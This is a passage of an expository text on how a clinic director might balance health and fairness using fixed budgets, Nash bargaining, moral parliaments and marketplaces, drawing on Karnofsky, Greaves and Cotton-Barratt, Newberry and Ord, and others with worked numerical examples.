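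Hare's answer was that people should be brought up to feel strongly about good principles, so that they do not break them whenever it seems useful. This makes the rules more secure, but Bernard Williams raised another objection. People with such feelings see fairness or loyalty as important in itself. Under Hare's theory, they must also see that commitment as a useful device when they reflect on it. Williams doubted that anyone could hold both attitudes without being divided, since what people think when they reflect also affects them at other times.

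Railton's example of the husband partly answers Williams's objection. The husband would not keep living in a way he thought indefensible, but he doesn't regard his love as a means to an end. Many people accept a condition like that on their commitments without feeling divided. Williams's objection is stronger if different people occupy the two levels, so that an elite knows the real standard and everyone else follows the rules, as in a colonial administration. He called this arrangement "Government House utilitarianism". If a clinic's board told staff that fairness mattered for its own sake, but privately valued it only for its effect on health, the staff would have good reason to feel deceived when they found out.

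Pluralists can also use two levels, judging rules by several measures and discarding any rule that another dominates, as the researchers did with the rules for allocating livers. The surviving rules may disagree, as when putting health first selects A-plus and minimums of 40 select C. The monist then has the advantage of being able to decide between them, but only with weights at the upper level. A director who still cannot narrow the 0.3 to 0.7 range of weights, even with plenty of time to reflect, would reject C but could not say whether A-plus or B was better.

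## Giving each value a share: budgets, votes and bargaining

A director who can't settle on weights for health and fairness could give each value its own budget or vote, and accept the plan that results. Philosophers and charitable funders developed most of these methods for a different problem, moral uncertainty, in which a person thinks that one moral theory is correct but doesn't know which. A pluralist thinks that health and fairness both matter, and may have no doubts about either. The methods work in much the same way for pluralists, but some of the reasons for using them apply only to people who are morally uncertain.

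### A fixed budget for each value

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained how Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, chose among causes. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of backing only its best guess.

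Such choices depend heavily on the trade-off rate. Karnofsky estimated that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years count equally, and none if hens don't matter. Very few rates make the two causes about equally good, so a funder who adopts one rate will usually find that one cause looks far better.

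Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the money anyway. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. An equal split does 14 units of good, while giving everything to the best one only doubles its five units to 10. Concentrating would do more good if a tenth of the budget did more than nine times as much good under the best worldview as under each of the others. At 10,000 times as much, an equal split would do 10,009 units and concentrating would do 20,000.

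This argument doesn't require separate budgets, because a funder who maximizes a single total would also spread the money. If every tenfold increase in spending doubles the good, the division that does the most good in the first example gives about 53 percent of the money to the best worldview and splits the rest equally among the others, for a total of about 15.7 units of good.

Karnofsky also has an argument for dividing the money that doesn't require adding up the good each cause does. In his example, ten people with incommensurable values must agree on a rule before they know which of them will control the money. Without an agreement, whoever gets the money achieves two units for their own cause and the others achieve nothing. With an equal split, each cause gets one unit. The person who gets control achieves half as much for their cause, but each person's expected result, measured on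 their own scale, rises from 0.2 units to 1. This argument suits pluralism better, although values, unlike people, can't be wronged by an unfair division.

A fixed budget also protects the clinic if its weights are badly wrong. Suppose the director has $20,000, and each $10,000 adds ten points to either value. With weights of 0.6 for health and 0.4 for the other value, a weighted sum puts everything into health and gains 12 points, while an even split gains 10. If health really deserves a weight of only 0.1, putting everything into health gains 2 points and the even split still gains 10. The split gains 2 points less than the weighted sum if the director's weights are right and 8 more if they are wrong, so the two policies are equally good on average when the director has an 80 percent chance of being right.

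Protecting each value's budget sacrifices more when opportunities change from year to year. Suppose $10,000 buys five points of health or one of fairness this year, and the reverse next year. If each value gets $10,000 a year, the two years yield six points of each. Spending the full $20,000 on health this year and on fairness next year would yield ten of each. Sempere (2023) makes this objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. It is another case of inconsistent trade-off rates.

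The fairness team could fix this by lending its money to the health team for a year. Sempere accepts that trading would help, but warns that the rates would depend on arbitrary things such as who negotiates harder. Sempere suspects that a funder would often do better to ask directly how much it values each outcome. Sempere thinks better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions but far more than a clinic could spend.

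*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) later proposed separate "buckets" of capital for different worldviews, with possible "fairness agreements" between them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Its newsletter, signed by Klemin, still lists worldview diversification among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. So a large funder can work this way for years, but there is no comparison with a similar funder that used one trade-off rate. Karnofsky did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, because such a donor is unlikely to run into diminishing returns.

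### Bargaining over the clinic's plan

Two teams that want to trade need some way to choose among the deals that would benefit both. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950:

1. Set a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make no deal.
2. Subtract it from each option's scores to find how much each side would gain.
3. Among the options that leave neither side worse off than the disagreement point, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

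*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists four conditions that only this rule meets in full. Rescaling one side's scores must not change the result, so the two sides need no common unit. No available option may be better than the chosen one for one side and worse for neither. Sides in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the rule did not choose must not change the choice.

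Suppose the clinic must choose among A, B, C and lotteries between A and B, and the disagreement point is (20, 20), the lowest available score on each value.

| Option | Average scores | Gains | Product of gains | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 20 | 60, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 20, 80 | 0, 60 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 45, 45 | 25, 25 | 625 | 45 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 50, 50 | 30, 30 | 900 | 50 |

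If the director cannot use lotteries, bargaining selects C, which no weighted sum would choose. If the director can use lotteries, bargaining selects the coin toss. When plan B has probability q, the gains are 60(1 − q) and 60q, and their product is largest when q is one-half.

The bargain can also give one value a larger share than the other. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) raises each gain to a power equal to the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, in that moral theory. If health has a power of 0.6 and fairness 0.4, the clinic should take A with a probability of 60 percent, which gives average scores of (56, 44). A weighted sum with the same numbers always picks A. As health's share rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the weighted sum switches from B to A, while the bargain raises the chance of A by two percentage points. If a director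 has only a rough idea of the right share, a small error therefore changes the decision less under the bargain.

### What can change the bargain

Real negotiators can often predict what will happen if talks fail. Two values held by one person don't negotiate, so the director has to choose the disagreement point, and different choices give different results:

| Disagreement point | Chance of plan B | Average scores |
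|---|---|---|
| (20, 20), the lowest scores among A, B and C | 50% | 50, 50 |
| (50, 40), last year's plan | 42% | 55, 45 |
| (60, 20), a fallback that favours health | 17% | 70, 30 |
| (0, 20), after someone adds a terrible plan | 67% | 40, 60 |

In the last row, someone proposes a plan at (0, 20), which nobody would choose. If the director sets the disagreement point at each value's lowest score among all the plans, the new plan lowers the fallback score for health, and the bargaining result shifts toward fairness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the point, which prevents this.

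As with equal weights, splitting health into physical and mental health can count it twice. If the two always have the same score and each of the three values has an equal say, the bargain moves from (50, 50) to (60, 40). The director can prevent this by dividing health's original bargaining power between the two, but must first notice that they overlap.

Finally, the number of decisions the director considers together matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality is strongly against killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

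If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each. She then has a one in four chance of both killing someone and funding the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions at once, she lets the two die and funds extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can bargain over a whole lifetime's decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

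Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters together, so she should. This is sensible, but a chooser who can hold fewer decisions in mind will miss some good deals.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the rule treats chance. If each theory values each extra dollar to its charity as much as the last, the rule rates dividing a donation equally between two charities and tossing a coin to decide which gets everything as equally good. They doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the standard approach, which weights each theory's scores by the decision-maker's credence in that theory and adds them up. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic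 Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

### A parliament and a marketplace

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament of moral theories, which he called "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the chooser's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option with little support cannot win by luck.

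In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about pigs but not clams, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who think eating pork is forbidden. The largest group wants the pie, and linguine is acceptable to the most delegates, 50 of the 100. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

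They also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses, but this is less clear for a plan like C. If health and fairness have equal numbers of delegates, each side gets an average of 50 when they fail to agree, and C offers only 45. Any plan below the straight line from A to B leaves at least one side worse off than the lottery it would face without a deal. The delegates would accept C only if they disliked gambling or the parliament had different rules.

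Newberry and Ord admit several problems. Majority votes can produce a cycle, as they did with the three apartments. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that is worse, by every theory's standards, than another available series. Taking all decisions together avoids this, but is too complex to do. Political theorists have not agreed on the best parliament for a country, so there is no accepted design to copy.

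Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a marketplace, treating each theory as an agent that owns a share of the chooser's money and can spend it or make deals. If two theories favour unrelated charities and have nothing to trade, the money is divided in proportion to the chooser's credence in each theory. A weighted sum would usually give everything to one charity. For example, if the chooser has 60 percent credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40 percent in one on which the reverse is true, deworming would get all the money.

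Trade matters most when spending on one theory's cause would undo spending on the other's. In another of their examples, one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors funding contraception. Each gives its own cause a score of 10, the opposing cause −10 and malaria nets 3. Splitting the money equally between the first two scores zero on both theories. Spending it all on nets scores 3 on both, which is the Nash solution.

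Choices that can't be settled by dividing money are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which a theory with 10 percent credence has a 10 percent chance of deciding. They disagree among themselves about whether a lottery is acceptable for deciding whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery.

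### When every value is genuine

A person who is unsure which theory is right can use their credences as shares, giving 60 percent of the money to a theory they are 60 percent confident in. A director who is certain that health and fairness both matter has no such number and must judge how large a share each deserves, which is close to the judgment about weights that the director was trying to avoid. Equal shares are a possible default, but the amount each value gets then depends on how the director divides up the list of values.

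Protection against extreme claims is useful when a theory is probably false, but it can be harmful when the stakes are real. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to them because there are about 10^19 of them. Nash bargaining offers some resistance to this, since multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a million doesn't change the result. But if an epidemic threatens the clinic's patients, a rule that keeps half the money for fairness would be a mistake. It would be better to move money from fairness to health during the epidemic and give fairness more of the budget afterwards, which requires bargaining over several years together.

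The shares could also change with the circumstances, but this needs care. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that some methods that let context change the weight of each moral theory can violate unanimity, which means they may fail to rank one action above another even when every theory prefers it. This can happen if the weights differ between the options being compared. If the clinic judged a plan scoring (85, 25) only by fairness and plan A only by health, A would win by 80 to 25, although it is worse on both values. The director should therefore fix the shares before comparing plans.

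The arguments for compromise and trade carry over more easily, because they require only that each value has its own scale and that some deals improve both scores. They apply whether the values are rival guesses about morality or two things the clinic really should care about.

### Shares over many years

A clinic that reserves some money for each value will never neglect one entirely, even if its weights are wrong or a new director has a favourite. Trading can then recover much of what rigid budgets waste. If two teams have equal budgets and returns don't diminish, pooling their money doubles what a shared project receives, so both gain only if each thinks the project is more than half as good as its own favourite. Teams can also lend each other money between years without a shared project, but someone has to make sure that the borrower repays.

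Bargaining with unequal shares takes at least as many judgments as setting weights. For ten values, the additive function described earlier needed 39 judgments. A Nash bargain takes 30 of the same questions to find the ten curves and nine more to set unequal shares, which also makes 39, and the director must still choose a disagreement point. Fixed budgets need only the nine judgments about shares. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, starts from the idea that ideal moral judgments are those that rational bargainers would agree to, and builds a theory of how people with limited resources think about morality. A busy director might similarly bargain only over large decisions and use fixed budgets for the rest.

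Funders who can do more calculation still have to choose a method. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gives each worldview a credence that sets its weight in the final recommendation. *Cross cause fund our first distribution round* describes combining the worldviews' scores by several methods, because no single method is universally accepted. Donors can then see which recommendations depend on the method, but somebody must still decide how much each method counts.

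Separate shares can also lead to deadlock. Suppose the disagreement point is last year's plan, at (50, 40), and lotteries are not allowed. A would reduce fairness, and B and C would reduce health, so the teams reach no deal and the clinic keeps last year's plan, as it would under the veto rule. Fixed budgets avoid this when each team can act alone, but not when the clinic must choose one building or one chief doctor.

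The director can prevent the deadlock by announcing that if the teams haven't agreed by a certain date, a coin toss will decide between A and B. Without a deal, each team then averages 50 on its own value. Neither can improve on that by refusing to agree, and both would gain from finding a plan at (55, 55) before the deadline.
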